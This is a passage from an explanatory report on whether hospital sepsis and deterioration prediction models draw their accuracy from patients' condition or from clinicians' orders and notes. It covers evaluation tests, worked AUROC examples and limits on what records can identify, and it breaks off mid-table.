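The nurse usually already knows that a patient with a red icon is at risk, as Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge. The score can still help the doctor, who may be looking after dozens of patients and may not have seen this one for hours. In the invented hospital with 10,000 patients, those who raised concern had a 47% risk of sepsis, and the others had a 2.4% risk. A doctor who doesn't know about a colleague's concern can't tell these groups apart.

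Nurses can phone about a concern, but in Romero-Brufau and colleagues' study their calls often didn't bring anyone to the bedside. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* notes that concerns in the record may not lead to immediate action either. Nurses can find it hard to justify a concern when the vital signs look normal. An icon that the whole team can see may support them, and it stays visible when the shift changes.

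A hospital could instead ask nurses to enter a worry score. A score would be easier to interpret, but nurses would have another form to fill in, whereas CONCERN uses entries they already make. The trial compared CONCERN only with usual care, so it doesn't show whether a worry score, or an equally visible icon based on vital signs, would have worked as well.

The trial gives good reason to think that expert foresight can be a legitimate input. Masking the surgeon's discharge plan and displaying the nurse's concern can both be sensible. The nurse's concern is useful to a doctor who doesn't know about it, and CONCERN's name and design make clear where the information comes from. Presenting the same score as an independent check on the nurse's judgement would be misleading, because a green icon may mean that the patient is well or only that the nurse hasn't noticed a problem.

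### What happens when documentation habits change

CONCERN's counts depend on which entries nurses choose to make. If a hospital starts requiring vital signs every two hours instead of every four, the number of entries doubles for everyone, and the model may rate healthy patients as high-risk until someone retrains it. When monitors send readings straight to the record, a reading no longer shows that a nurse chose to take it. Rossetti and colleagues expect nurses to add more comments to the automatic readings, and plan to adapt the model.

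Short staffing could have the opposite effect. A nurse with too many patients may be worried about one of them but have no time for extra entries, so the icon stays green. The trial took place during the pandemic, when Rossetti and colleagues describe staffing as poor, and mortality was still lower with CONCERN. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how the score performed on the worst-staffed shifts.

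The icon can also change the entries that determine its colour. Suppose a ward checks patients every four hours, or every two hours if their icon is yellow. A patient whose icon turns yellow has six sets of vital signs in 12 hours instead of three, which may keep the icon yellow after the nurse has stopped worrying. Groenwold's "curse of knowing" could also apply if nurses who learn how the score works add entries to get a doctor's attention.

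Documentation can also differ between groups of patients, as temperature readings did between Black and White patients in intensive care. Rossetti and colleagues corrected CONCERN's score for demographic biases, but a hospital where staff document differently may need other corrections.

If the alarm works, retraining the model can introduce a new error. Suppose that 10% of patients with a burst of extra entries used to die, and that faster treatment after CONCERN's introduction lowers this to 6%. A model trained on the new records would predict a 6% risk for such patients, for the same reason that pneumonia patients with asthma looked safe. If doctors then respond less urgently because the score is lower, the risk could return to 10%.

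## How to test whether a model depends on the expert's judgement

CONCERN's designers built it to rely on nurses' judgement. Most hospital models have dozens or hundreds of inputs, and their developers can't easily tell how much of the accuracy comes from what staff already suspect. Five tests can help by examining the model's inputs, the timing of its predictions and the experts' own forecasts, but none of them rules out every alternative explanation.

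### Tracing each input to its origin

The first test requires the history of the record as well as its final contents. A blood test has separate times for when the nurse took the sample, when the laboratory produced the result and when staff could see it. Yang and colleagues point out that these can be hours apart. Staff also correct entries, so the value in today's database may not be the one a model would have received at the time.

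The developer then takes three steps:

1. Choose a sample of prediction times and rebuild the record as it stood at each one.
2. Label each input as routine, triggered by a protocol, or chosen by a clinician.
3. Check whether the inputs that clinicians chose will exist when the hospital wants to use the model.

For example, suppose the doctor who ordered the 71-year-old woman's blood culture at 02:30 also ordered a lactate test, and the result came back at 03:10. Her 03:00 score can use the lactate order but not the result. If the hospital wants to find patients no doctor has examined yet, the order won't exist either.

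The second step is the hardest. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest inferring routine practice from how often a charge appears. If 95% of patients have a blood count on the morning after bowel surgery, the test is probably routine, and if 6% have a blood culture, someone probably chose to order it. But a ward rule that requires a culture for every temperature above 38.5 °C would also produce uncommon orders that involve no judgement. Ward protocols and the reasons doctors enter with their orders are better evidence, where they exist.

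This test shows where judgement could enter the model. It doesn't show whether the model uses it.

### Training on actions and measurements separately

For the second test, the developer trains three models on the same patients, with the same label and prediction times. One uses only clinician-initiated data, one only routine measurements, and one all the data. Using the same patients avoids the main weakness of Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' comparison, in which the full-record results came from other hospitals.

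The model with routine measurements should use only scheduled readings. If nurses check vital signs at 02:00 and 06:00, and a worried nurse adds a reading at 03:30, the developer should leave out the extra reading. Results of tests that doctors chose to order don't clearly belong to either group, so the developer can include them in a fourth model to measure how much they add.

The results might look like this:

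| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' actions | 0.80 |
| Routine measurements | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.83 |

Adding actions to the routine measurements raises accuracy by 0.07, and adding the measurements to the actions raises it by 0.03. The two kinds of data overlap, so neither number is the share of accuracy that comes from judgement. For example, a fast pulse is a measurement that can also lead an expert to order a test, and the full model could be using the pulse or the order.

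The test is most useful when one of the gaps is close to zero. If the full model is no better than the one using only routine measurements, the hospital can remove the clinicians' actions from the model and lose little accuracy. If it's no better than the one using only those actions, its accuracy is no evidence that it detects anything the staff missed.

### Choosing a recognition proxy

In the third test, the developer picks a recognition proxy, discards every score from after it and measures the accuracy of the rest. This is the test on which the first Epic sepsis model did no better than chance. The calculation is simple, but the result depends on the proxy. Yang and colleagues describe four kinds:

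| Proxy | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written suspicion | A ward-round note that mentions a possible bile leak | Closest to the moment of recognition | Doctors may write it late or not at all |
| Investigation | Blood culture, scan, specialist's visit | Clear time | A protocol may trigger it |
| Treatment | Antibiotics, transfer to intensive care | Definite decision | Usually comes after the first suspicion |
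| Formal documentation | Diagnosis code, complication grade | Easy to extract | Can come days late |

If the recorded time used as a proxy for when the expert noticed a problem is too late, the model's warnings will seem earlier relative to the expert than they were. For example, surgeons grade some complications of liver and pancreatic surgery on fixed days after the operation, so a model could give its alarm well before the grade but days after the surgeon noticed the problem.

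A proxy can also be too early. In Kamran and colleagues' study, a quarter of the septic patients who had antibiotics ordered had the order more than 11 hours before they met the criteria for sepsis. Some of those orders may have been to treat a different infection, or to prevent one during surgery. Treating every order as a sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis would discard scores from hours when nobody suspected it.

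Since no proxy is exact, the developer should repeat the test with earlier and later proxies. Wong and colleagues used antibiotic, lactate and culture orders separately, and none lowered the second Epic model's AUROC by more than 0.02 at any of the four health systems. The agreement among these results is more convincing than any one of them. In Dutta and colleagues' study of the same model, the test gave a very different result with the lactate order than with the other proxies.

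Some patients have no proxy before they meet the criteria. Wong and colleagues kept these patients' scores up to the onset of sepsis. This seems better than excluding the patients, because an alarm could help most when doctors are slow to recognise sepsis.

Another option is to divide the patients instead of their scores. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* separates septic patients by whether staff suspected sepsis within 30 minutes of triage, as shown by a blood culture order or a set of screening orders started by a nurse. The model's sensitivity among the other septic patients measures how well it finds cases that staff hadn't yet suspected.

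### A worked example with eight patients

In an invented cohort, a model scores eight patients at four times during their first day. Patients A to D meet the criteria for sepsis at hour 26. For each of them, a nurse writes a note of concern at hour 8, and a doctor orders a blood culture at hour 14 and antibiotics at hour 20. Patients E to H never develop sepsis, and nobody writes or orders anything unusual for them.

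| Patient | Sepsis? | Hour 6 | Hour 12 | Hour 18 | Hour 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4 | 12 | 30 | 55 |
| B | Yes | 6 | 9 | 28 | 40 |
| C | Yes | 11 | 15 | 35 | 48 |
| D | Yes | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| E | No | 5 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| F | No | 8 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| G | No | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| H | No | 7 | 6 | 18 | 12 |

The developer takes each patient's highest score and moves the cut-off earlier. One version of the test stops only the septic patients' scores at the cut-off. The other stops everyone's scores at the same hour:

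| Scores from before | AUROC, others keep all scores | AUROC, same hours for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The sepsis criteria | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| The antibiotic order | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The culture order | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| The nurse's note | 0.06 | 0.50 |

Before the culture order, the septic patients' highest scores are 12, 9, 15 and 5. The other patients' highest scores over the whole day are 14, 13, 7 and 18, so the septic patient ranks higher in only 5 of the 16 pairs, or 0.31. If everyone's scores stop at hour 14, the other patients' highest scores are 7, 10, 4 and 7, and the septic patient ranks higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, or 0.75. The numbers in the middle column are very low because the other patients had more chances to get a high score.

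The right-hand column is the fairer one, and the result there depends on the proxy. The model does fairly well before the doctor orders a culture, but no better than guessing before the nurse writes a note. So it might help the doctor, but there's no sign that it detects anything before the nurse does.

### Making the comparison equal

The right-hand column still doesn't isolate the effect of the nurse's concern, because at hour 6 the model has much less data than at hour 24, and sepsis is 20 hours away instead of two. The fourth test is meant to hold the amount of data and the time to sepsis equal.

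Patients develop sepsis at different times, so each patient without sepsis needs an artificial end point to equalise the hours of observation. The Berlin researchers took this end point from a paired patient with sepsis. *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* instead uses a random time during the stay.

To account for the amount of data, a developer can repeat Kamran and colleagues' two checks by comparing patients with similar numbers of orders and running a model without clinicians' orders at the same cut-offs. Suppose that, in the invented cohort, the model without orders falls from 0.81 before the sepsis criteria are met to 0.69 before the culture is ordered, while the full model falls from 0.94 to 0.75. The full model loses about 0.06 more, which might reflect its use of notes and orders. But with only 16 pairs, a difference of 0.06 amounts to one pair being ranked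 differently. A real study needs far more patients, and its margins of error must account for repeated scores from the same patient not being independent.

How far ahead the model has to predict also matters. In US intensive care data, the Berlin researchers' main model had an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within six hours and 0.87 within one hour. A developer could control for this by using only the model's scores from six hours before sepsis, and comparing patients who already had a culture order with those who didn't. However, doctors probably recognise the most obvious cases first, so the model might do better on patients with an order even if it didn't use the order.

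Moving the cut-off can also remove patients from the test. If patient D's doctor had ordered the culture at hour 4, D would have no score from before the order. The share of patients with sepsis would fall from four in eight to three in seven. The AUROC before the culture order would rise from 0.75 to 0.92, because the model ranked D lowest of the septic patients. For reasons like these, Yang and colleagues warn against treating the change in accuracy as a measure of how much clinicians' judgement contributed.

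### Testing whether experts know more than the record

The fifth test examines the experts instead of the model. Alur and colleagues ask whether experts' forecasts contain information about the outcome that the recorded inputs lack. Their test works like this:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the experts' two forecasts.
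3. Count the errors in the resulting dataset, and repeat the process 1,000 times.
4. Find how often the shuffled forecasts do as well as the real ones. If this is very rare, the experts probably know something that isn't in the inputs.

In a study of doctors' decisions to admit or discharge patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, swapping the decisions for a pair of patients changed the number of errors only if the two had different decisions and different outcomes. That was true of 44 of the 1,000 pairs. In 42 of those, the real decisions led to fewer errors than the swapped ones, which would almost never happen by chance.

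Using more pairs gives stronger evidence but less exact matches. With 100 pairs, the real decisions were better in five and worse in one, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. With all 1,808 possible pairs, they were better in 66 and worse in four, but 265 of the pairs didn't match exactly. Some of the doctors' apparent extra knowledge could therefore come from differences in the recorded items.

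A positive result doesn't show what the experts know. Their knowledge could be intuition or a plain fact that the inputs omit. Alur and colleagues give the example of a patient's use of blood thinners, which makes severe bleeding more likely but isn't part of the risk score.

The test shows whether experts have any extra knowledge that their orders could reflect, but not whether a prediction model uses it. A developer could also swap the orders themselves to see whether they add information beyond the other inputs.

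When a model has hundreds of inputs, no two patients match on all of them. Alur and colleagues note that their method can instead pair patients by a particular model's prediction, which tests whether the experts have information about the outcome that the prediction doesn't capture. The reverse test seems even more useful to a hospital. If doctors write down their own risk estimates, a developer can pair patients with the same estimate and swap the model's scores within each pair to test whether the scores add information to the doctors' estimates.

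The method assumes that the experts' decisions don't affect the outcome. If a doctor admits a patient and treatment prevents the patient's death, the admission can look like a mistake. This was less of a problem in the bleeding study, because urgent treatment to stop the bleeding counted as a bad outcome, and a different specialist usually decided whether to give it.

### Why removing one input doesn't settle the question

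It is quicker to check which inputs influence the model most, or to delete the orders and see how far accuracy falls. Yang and colleagues argue that neither method can establish how much clinicians' judgement contributes, partly because staff who suspect a problem take physiological measurements as well as placing orders.

In an illustration by Shahin and colleagues, patients who had no lactate test get a lactate value of −1. The lactate column then shows exactly who was tested, so deleting the separate column for orders removes no information.

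Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.85 with all its columns, 0.85 with the order column removed, and 0.79 with both the order and lactate columns removed. The model looks independent of the doctor's suspicion when only the order column is removed. Removing both columns may overstate that dependence, because it also removes real information about the patient's blood. The doctor's suspicion could therefore account for anywhere from none to all of the 0.06 drop.

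Measures of feature importance have the same problem, since they can divide credit between overlapping inputs in different ways. A high score for blood oxygen might reflect the oxygen level itself, or the extra readings a worried nurse took.

### Claims that a model sees a change before clinicians do

A hospital that wants to predict sepsis before the first order can rely mainly on the third and fourth tests. Yang and colleagues propose a stricter scheme for testing the stronger claim that a model detects a patient's decline before the clinicians do.

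Accurate forecasts of a later event aren't enough to support this claim. Suppose a model correctly gives one group of patients a 30% risk of a complication and another group a 70% risk. Let p be the chance that a patient has already begun to deteriorate, α the risk of the complication for patients who have, and β the risk for those who haven't. If nothing else in the record affects the risk once that state is known, then

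risk of the complication = αp + β(1 − p)

The complication occurs in 30% of one group and 70% of the other. If every deteriorating patient develops it and nobody else does, then 30% of the first group and 70% of the second are already deteriorating. But if 80% of deteriorating patients and 20% of the others develop it, those shares are about 17% and 83%. The records of inputs and complications look the same in both cases, so they can't show which is true.

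Early warning of the event isn't enough either, because it has two parts:

time from alarm to event = time from alarm to recognition + time from recognition to event

For the 71-year-old woman, if the culture order counts as recognition and the antibiotic as the event, this gives 40 = −30 + 70 minutes. If the nurse had given the antibiotic an hour later, the apparent warning would have grown from 40 to 100 minutes, even though the alarm would still have come 30 minutes after the order.

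The scheme therefore starts with an independent judgement of the patient's condition. In Yang and colleagues' example, reviewers judge whether each patient has departed from the expected recovery on the third day after pancreatic surgery, using only the observations, drain output and laboratory results available by 06:00. The sample includes patients with and without later complications, but the reviewers don't know which are which and don't see the model's scores. A patient who departs from the expected course and then recovers without help still counts as having departed from it.

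To avoid hindsight bias, reviewers can read each patient's record in stages and commit to a judgement before seeing the next stage. Validated rules could replace the reviewers for some conditions.

The second part compares the model's scores with these judgements. The comparison shows whether the scores separate patients who have departed from those who haven't, whether the probabilities are accurate, and how many false alarms staff would get per day of patient care.

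The third part compares the alarm with the proxy. Suppose the reviewers find too little evidence of a departure at 18:00 but enough at midnight, and the doctor orders a scan at 05:00. The change became recognisable at some point between 18:00 and midnight, so the meaning of an alarm depends on when it goes off:

| First alarm | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 17:00 | A prediction, made before the change was recognisable |
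| 21:00 | Unclear whether the alarm or the change came first |
| 02:00 | Recognition, three hours before the doctor's order |
| 06:00 | An hour after the doctor's order |

Only the 02:00 alarm clearly supports the claim. The rule is deliberately cautious, since the 21:00 alarm may also have been a correct response to a change that had already happened.

The scheme has gaps. Patients whom clinicians never recognised have no proxy time, so they count towards the model's accuracy but not its timing, even though they may be the patients who most need an alarm. The reviewers' judgement also isn't fully independent of the clinicians'. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may see measurements that staff took because they were worried. Hiding the orders would help only partly, because reviewers could still infer from an unscheduled lactate result that someone had asked for it.

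The scheme is also only a proposal. Yang and colleagues analysed no dataset, so we don't know how often reviewers would agree or how well any existing model would perform. They suggest that one group of reviewers could judge every case and a second group could judge only a sample, but they don't estimate the cost.

By a rough calculation, the workload would be substantial but manageable. Judging 200 patients every six hours for five days requires 4,000 assessments. At three minutes each, that is 200 hours of a specialist's time, plus 40 hours for a second reviewer to repeat a fifth of the assessments. If only 5% of patients depart from the expected course, a random sample of 200 would contain about ten departures, too few to measure much. The hospital could deliberately include more patients with complications, but it would then have to reweight the results to estimate how many false alarms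 staff would see in practice.

The model should also run silently during the test, so that its alerts don't change when doctors act. This may be difficult in a hospital that already uses such a model. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both Epic models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

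## Whether records alone can separate the patient's state from the clinician's judgement

Each of those tests leaves some doubt about whether a model's accuracy comes from patients' condition or from clinicians' decisions. Shahin and colleagues prove that neither more data nor a better algorithm can remove this doubt for two obvious approaches. One is to divide a medical test's predictive information between its result and the decision to order it. The other is to look for patterns that hold in several hospitals, on the theory that biology is the same everywhere while medical habits differ.

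### Lactate in patients nobody tested

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and its doctors order a lactate test for 400 of them, mostly because they suspect sepsis:

| | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, high lactate | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Tested, normal lactate | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Not tested | 600 | 60 (10%) |

To compare how well the lactate level and the test order predict death, a researcher needs to know the lactate levels of the 600 untested patients. Suppose 60 of them have high lactate. If six of those 60 die, lactate doesn't help predict death among untested patients. If nearly all 60 die, lactate identifies almost every death. The hospital's records would be the same in both cases, because nobody measured these patients' lactate.

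The difference is large when measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The order alone gives 0.028 bits of information about who will die. The lactate level adds 0.037 bits if it predicts nothing among untested patients, and almost 0.318 bits if it identifies nearly all their deaths. The order's own information is therefore between 8% and 44% of the total. Shahin and colleagues' formula gives the width of the range for lactate as the share of untested patients times the uncertainty about their outcomes, or 0.6 × 0.469 = 0.281 bits here. Having ten times as many patients in the same proportions would not change this width.

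This result applies when the decision to test may depend on the lactate level itself, directly or through the doctor's suspicion. If the decision depended only on recorded facts, tested patients could stand in for similar untested ones. In *ICYM2I*, Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) made that assumption to compare electrocardiograms with chest X-rays for detecting structural heart disease. Only 12.8% of their 98,397 patients had an X-ray, so they gave extra weight to patients with X-rays who resembled those without. For example, if one in four similar patients had an X-ray, that patient would count as four.

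This correction reduced the share of information found only in the X-rays from about 5% of the total to 1.8%, mainly because the estimate of information common to both tests rose from 0.10 to 0.48. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that no data can test their assumption. That assumption would fail if doctors ordered X-rays for patients who looked breathless and nobody recorded the breathlessness.

### A missing result and a result that never existed

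Every patient has some lactate in their blood, but a lactate result exists only if someone takes a sample and a laboratory analyses it. If the laboratory loses the result, it is missing. If nobody orders the test, Shahin and colleagues call the result undefined. Modellers often fill the gap with an impossible number, such as −1:

| Patient | Lactate ordered? | Result (mmol/L) | Number in the model's data |
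|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| B | Yes | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| C | No | Undefined | −1 |
| D | No | Undefined | −1 |

The last column therefore records whether the test was ordered as well as its result. Partial information decomposition cannot separate the two. This method divides the information two inputs give about an outcome into what they share, what is unique to each, and what only the combination provides. With −1 in the data, every standard version of the method classifies all of the order's information as shared with lactate and none as unique to the order. It would do so even if lactate results predicted nothing among tested patients and only the doctors' suspicion was informative.

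Other ways of handling the missing results have similar problems. An analysis of only the tested patients can't measure the effect of ordering the test, because they all had it. A modeller could instead fill in plausible values, but these hide who was tested only if they have exactly the same distribution as the real results. Otherwise, the column still contains information about who was tested, and that information depends on the modeller's rule for filling it in. Using each patient's actual blood level would avoid artificial values, but nobody knows that level for the 600 untested patients.

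### The same biology with different death rates

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, describe the intuition behind comparing hospitals, which is that a pattern found in several of them is more likely to hold in a new one. Such a pattern doesn't necessarily reflect biology. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, proved in a more general setting that stability alone can't identify hidden causes. Shahin and colleagues give a medical example that a reader can check by hand.

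Two hospitals, here called North and South, have 1,000 patients each. Sepsis affects 30% of patients at North and 70% at South. At both hospitals, a model flags 90% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it, and the risk of death is 80% with sepsis and 20% without it.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with sepsis | 270 (216 die) | 630 (504 die) |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 70 (14 die) | 30 (6 die) |
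| All flagged patients | 340 (230 die, 67.6%) | 660 (510 die, 77.3%) |

The death rate among flagged patients is 9.6 percentage points higher at South than at North, although biology and care are identical. This is because false alarms make up 21% of flagged patients at North and only 5% at South. The gap is the same among patients without a flag, whose death rates are 22.7% at North and 32.4% at South.

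Someone who sees only the flags and the deaths could explain them just as well by assuming that the flag is always right and the hospitals provide different care:

| | Different patients | Different care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, North and South | 30%, 70% | 34%, 66% |
| Errors in the flag | 10% | None |
| Death rate with sepsis | 80%, 80% | 67.6%, 77.3% |
| Death rate without sepsis | 20%, 20% | 22.7%, 32.4% |
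| Death rate among flagged patients | 67.6%, 77.3% | 67.6%, 77.3% |
| Effect of moving a septic patient from North to South | None | 9.6 points higher risk |

A study with about 340 flagged patients at each hospital would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. But even a much larger study could not show which explanation is right, and the explanations have opposite implications for a doctor deciding where to send a patient.

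A comparison between hospitals can still refute something. Patients with the same flag should die at the same rate everywhere if three conditions hold:

- Patients in the same true state have the same risk of death at every hospital.
- Once the patient's state and hospital are known, neither the test order nor the flag affects the outcome.
- Patients with the same flag have the same mix of true states at every hospital.

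A gap shows that at least one condition is false, but it doesn't show which one. In the table, "different patients" violates the last condition and "different care" violates the first. The condition about orders may also fail in practice, because a high lactate result can lead to treatment that saves the patient.

### When hospitals agree

Equal death rates at two hospitals don't prove that the biology is the same at both, because differences can cancel out. Suppose half the flagged patients at each hospital are frail. At North, 70% of the frail patients and 70% of the robust ones die. At South, 90% of the frail patients and 50% of the robust ones die. The overall rate is 70% at both hospitals, even though the risk for each kind of patient differs between them.

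Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, and Shahin and colleagues accept that agreement makes the three conditions together more plausible. But agreement can also count against them. In their example, flagged patients die at different rates in the two hospitals even though the biology is the same, because the hospitals have different patients and the flag makes mistakes. If the rates had been equal, something else, such as better care at South, would have had to offset the difference in patients. So agreement is hard to interpret unless we know how similar the patients are.

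Rockenschaub and colleagues found a case in which stable accuracy was misleading. A sepsis model trained on one set of US intensive care records had an AUROC of 0.749 on that set and 0.769 on another. A model trained on the second set reached 0.824 on it, so the first model had failed to capture much of what was predictable about those patients.

They also tested five training methods designed to favour relationships that hold across hospitals, using 334,812 intensive care stays from four sources in the United States and Europe. None consistently did better than ordinary training on the pooled records. Each model learned from only three sources, so the methods might do better with more.

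### How large a gap different patients could explain

The gap between North and South becomes more informative if researchers know how often the flag is wrong. For each assumed error rate, they can work out how many patients at each hospital must have sepsis, and then the largest gap that shared biology allows:

| Error rate of the flag | Largest gap under shared biology |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.9 points |
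| 5% | 7.5 points |
| 10% | 16.0 points |

Differences between patients can explain the whole 9.6-point gap only if the flag's error rate is at least about 6.3%. If specialists reviewed a sample of patients and found an error rate of only 2%, something else would have to explain part of the gap. This assumes that the flag has the same error rate among septic and non-septic patients, and at both hospitals. Under those assumptions, shared biology fits the death rates of flagged and unflagged patients exactly only if the error rate is 10%, so a review that found a clearly different rate would count against shared biology.

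### Testing everyone, or choosing patients at random

Some tests, such as a complete blood count, are routine for nearly every hospital patient. This avoids the problem of not knowing untested patients' results, but even if North and South both tested everyone, the same flag could still mark different kinds of patients at each. Shahin and colleagues prove that, under either of two sets of conditions, universal tests can be used to determine whether biology is shared.

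Records could separate the patient's state from the clinician's judgement if they included a test that works identically at every hospital and captures everything about the patient's body that affects the outcome. Every relevant bodily state would also have to occur at every hospital. Researchers could then compare death rates among patients with the same result. With a perfect sepsis test, they could find the 30% and 70% in the example and the death rates of 80% and 20%, but no such test exists.

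The other possibility is to use two imperfect yes-or-no tests for a condition that patients either have or don't have. Two tests have four possible combinations of results, which gives three independent proportions at each hospital, or six across two hospitals. The six unknowns are the share of patients with the condition at each hospital and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Researchers can solve for these and then calculate the death rates of patients with and without the condition.

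This works only if the two hospitals have different shares of patients with the condition. Each test must also be better than guessing and equally accurate at both hospitals. Among patients in the same true state at the same hospital, the two tests' errors must be unrelated to each other and to whether the patient dies. The errors could be related if, for example, both tests used the same badly stored blood sample. Hospital records can't confirm these conditions, but most of them concern how laboratory tests behave, which laboratories can study directly.

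A hospital could also vary its testing deliberately. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) discusses a similar problem in surveys, where very rich and very poor people may not report their incomes. No algorithm can recover the true distribution of incomes from the answers alone, however large the survey, but researchers can follow up a random sample of the people who didn't answer. The hospital with 600 untested patients could likewise measure lactate in a random 300 of them. About 30 of those would die, enough to tell whether high lactate accounts for nearly all the deaths or only about a tenth. But if doctors acted on the results, the extra tests could change who dies.

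Changes in policy provide weaker evidence of the same kind. In Rhee and colleagues' study of suspected sepsis, lactate tests became more common after the US reporting rule. If doctors had previously tested mainly the patients with high lactate, the additional tests should have lowered the typical result. But the median of patients' highest readings went from 2.0 to 2.1 mmol/L, which suggests that the patients who would previously have gone untested didn't have much lower lactate. This is only tentative evidence, because the rule also requires a second test after a high result, which can raise a patient's highest reading.

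### Good predictions and partial answers

These theorems are about why a pattern exists. A model can predict well without anyone knowing why, and testing it at a new hospital still measures its accuracy there. Prediction depends on whether ordering habits will stay the same. When doctors in Groenwold's simulation switched to measuring a random half of patients, the model that relied on whether a test was missing became little better than guessing, but the AUROC of one that filled in estimated values rose from 0.622 to 0.663.

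Assumptions can also make the question about causes answerable. Mohan and Pearl show that a second variable recorded for everyone can sometimes reveal how incomes are distributed, even when some people don't report theirs. Suppose that, among people who report their income, 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners have long work experience. If 50% of everyone surveyed has long experience, then 40% must be high earners, because 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. This requires that experience doesn't affect whether people report their income, except through income itself. Breathing rate couldn't be used this way to fill in for missing lactate results if doctors consider it when they decide whom to test.

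*Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data* (2026) assumes instead that a value does not directly influence whether it is recorded, once other variables, including hidden ones, are taken into account. That seems more plausible for lactate, since a doctor can't see the level before ordering the test. But the proof needs further assumptions, including one about how likely patients are to have every measurement.

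Weaker assumptions can narrow the range without giving a single answer. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population for the coronavirus, so the test results alone barely narrowed down how many people had been infected. Tested people usually had symptoms or a known contact, so Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, assumed that untested people were no more likely to have been infected. That assumption and a rough range for the test's accuracy put the infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7%.

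The same approach works for the hospital with 600 untested patients. Among tested patients, those with high lactate were four times as likely to die as those with normal lactate. Suppose that high lactate multiplies the risk of death among untested patients by between one and four. The lactate level then adds 0.037 to 0.059 bits, and the order's own information makes up 32% to 44% of the total. Without that assumption, the range is 8% to 44%. The records can't confirm the factor of four, but doctors can judge whether it is reasonable, and testing a random sample of untested patients could check it.

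## Building and using models for patients no one has yet worried about

Records can't fully separate a patient's condition from a clinician's judgement, but a developer can still choose what a model learns and when it runs. The right choices depend on the decision that the model should inform. Yang and colleagues want developers to begin by specifying the patients, the stage of care, the outcome, how far ahead the model predicts and how often it updates. The answers differ for three tools that a hospital might build from the same records:

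| Tool | Decision | Prediction time | Permitted inputs | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage tool | Whom a doctor should see first | Minutes after arrival | Age, medical history, first vital signs, the patient's own answers | Need for urgent treatment |
| Bed-planning tool | How many staff and beds tomorrow requires | Every evening | Everything in the record by then | Discharge or transfer under the usual care |
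| Ward alarm | Whom someone should examine now | Day and night, until someone suspects a problem | Scheduled measurements and past history | Deterioration, whether or not staff noticed it |

The bed-planning tool may use every clinician action, including a surgeon's discharge plan, because it forecasts what will happen under usual care. The triage tool can't use test orders because nobody has examined the patient yet. The ward alarm is the difficult case because many patients already have orders when it runs, but the hospital wants it for patients who have none.

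### Choosing the target

An alarm depends less on staff decisions if its label comes from measurements or reviewers' judgements instead of orders.

Another option is to count the treatment as part of the outcome. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, call this a composite outcome and suggest it for cases where treatment has very probably prevented an imminent event. In the invented hospital where 95% of asthmatics with pneumonia went to intensive care, asthmatics died less often than other patients, which made asthma look protective. It no longer looks protective if the target is "death or intensive care", because the figure is then 96% for asthmatics (95% plus a fifth of the remaining 5%) and about 30% for everyone else.

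But the 96% mostly reflects the hospital's habit of sending asthmatics to intensive care. The composite would be the same even if half of them would have recovered in an ordinary bed. The composite works best for treatments that doctors give only to patients who clearly need them, such as a ventilator.

### Training on the hours before anyone worried

A developer who wants a model to make predictions before clinicians recognize the problem should also train it on data from that period. For the 71-year-old woman, this means keeping the record as it stood at 02:15 and discarding everything from the culture order at 02:30 onwards. Patients without sepsis need comparable cut-offs, or the model will be able to identify them by the length of their records.

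Leaving out later scores only when testing the model doesn't correct what it learned in training. In the invented hospital with 10,000 patients, the model trained on records from after doctors had assessed everyone gave every patient a risk of only 3.4% at admission. If the developer trains the same model on records from admission, when nobody has an order yet, the absence of an order carries no information, and the model predicts 10% for everyone, which is the true average. It still can't tell patients apart, but it no longer understates their average risk.

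The cost is data. A patient whom doctors suspect on arrival contributes nothing to training, and the remaining patients may have subtler illness.

Removing orders from the inputs isn't enough if missing test results still show who was tested. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sepsis model by Delahanty and colleagues, which had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97. Its developers replaced missing values with −9,999 because this worked better than the alternatives they had tried. If a doctor hadn't suspected sepsis and so hadn't ordered a lactate test, the model received −9,999 as the patient's lactate. The paper also cites a review of 107 prediction models, none of which accounted for clinicians choosing whom to measure.

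### Predicting sepsis at triage

Prasad and colleagues tried to build a model that needs no such choice. They studied emergency patients in Massachusetts who had at least a mild abnormality in their vital signs or went to intensive care. They split a first group of 1,663 patients, from one hospital in 2014–16, into training and test sets. A second group had 784 patients from four hospitals in 2016–18.

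The simplest model, which they called "bland", used age, sex and the first vital signs, including a score for consciousness. A second model added whether the patient had a major chronic illness and the answers to three yes-or-no questions:

- Did anyone report fatigue or an altered mental state?
- Had someone documented a concern about bacterial infection before the patient arrived?
- Did the patient have both a localised symptom, such as flank pain, and a general sign of infection, such as fever?

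A third model could use any information available at triage and ended up with 24 inputs. The researchers compared all three with qSOFA, a short bedside score based on blood pressure, breathing rate and mental state.

| Model | AUROC, test patients at the first hospital | AUROC, four hospitals later |
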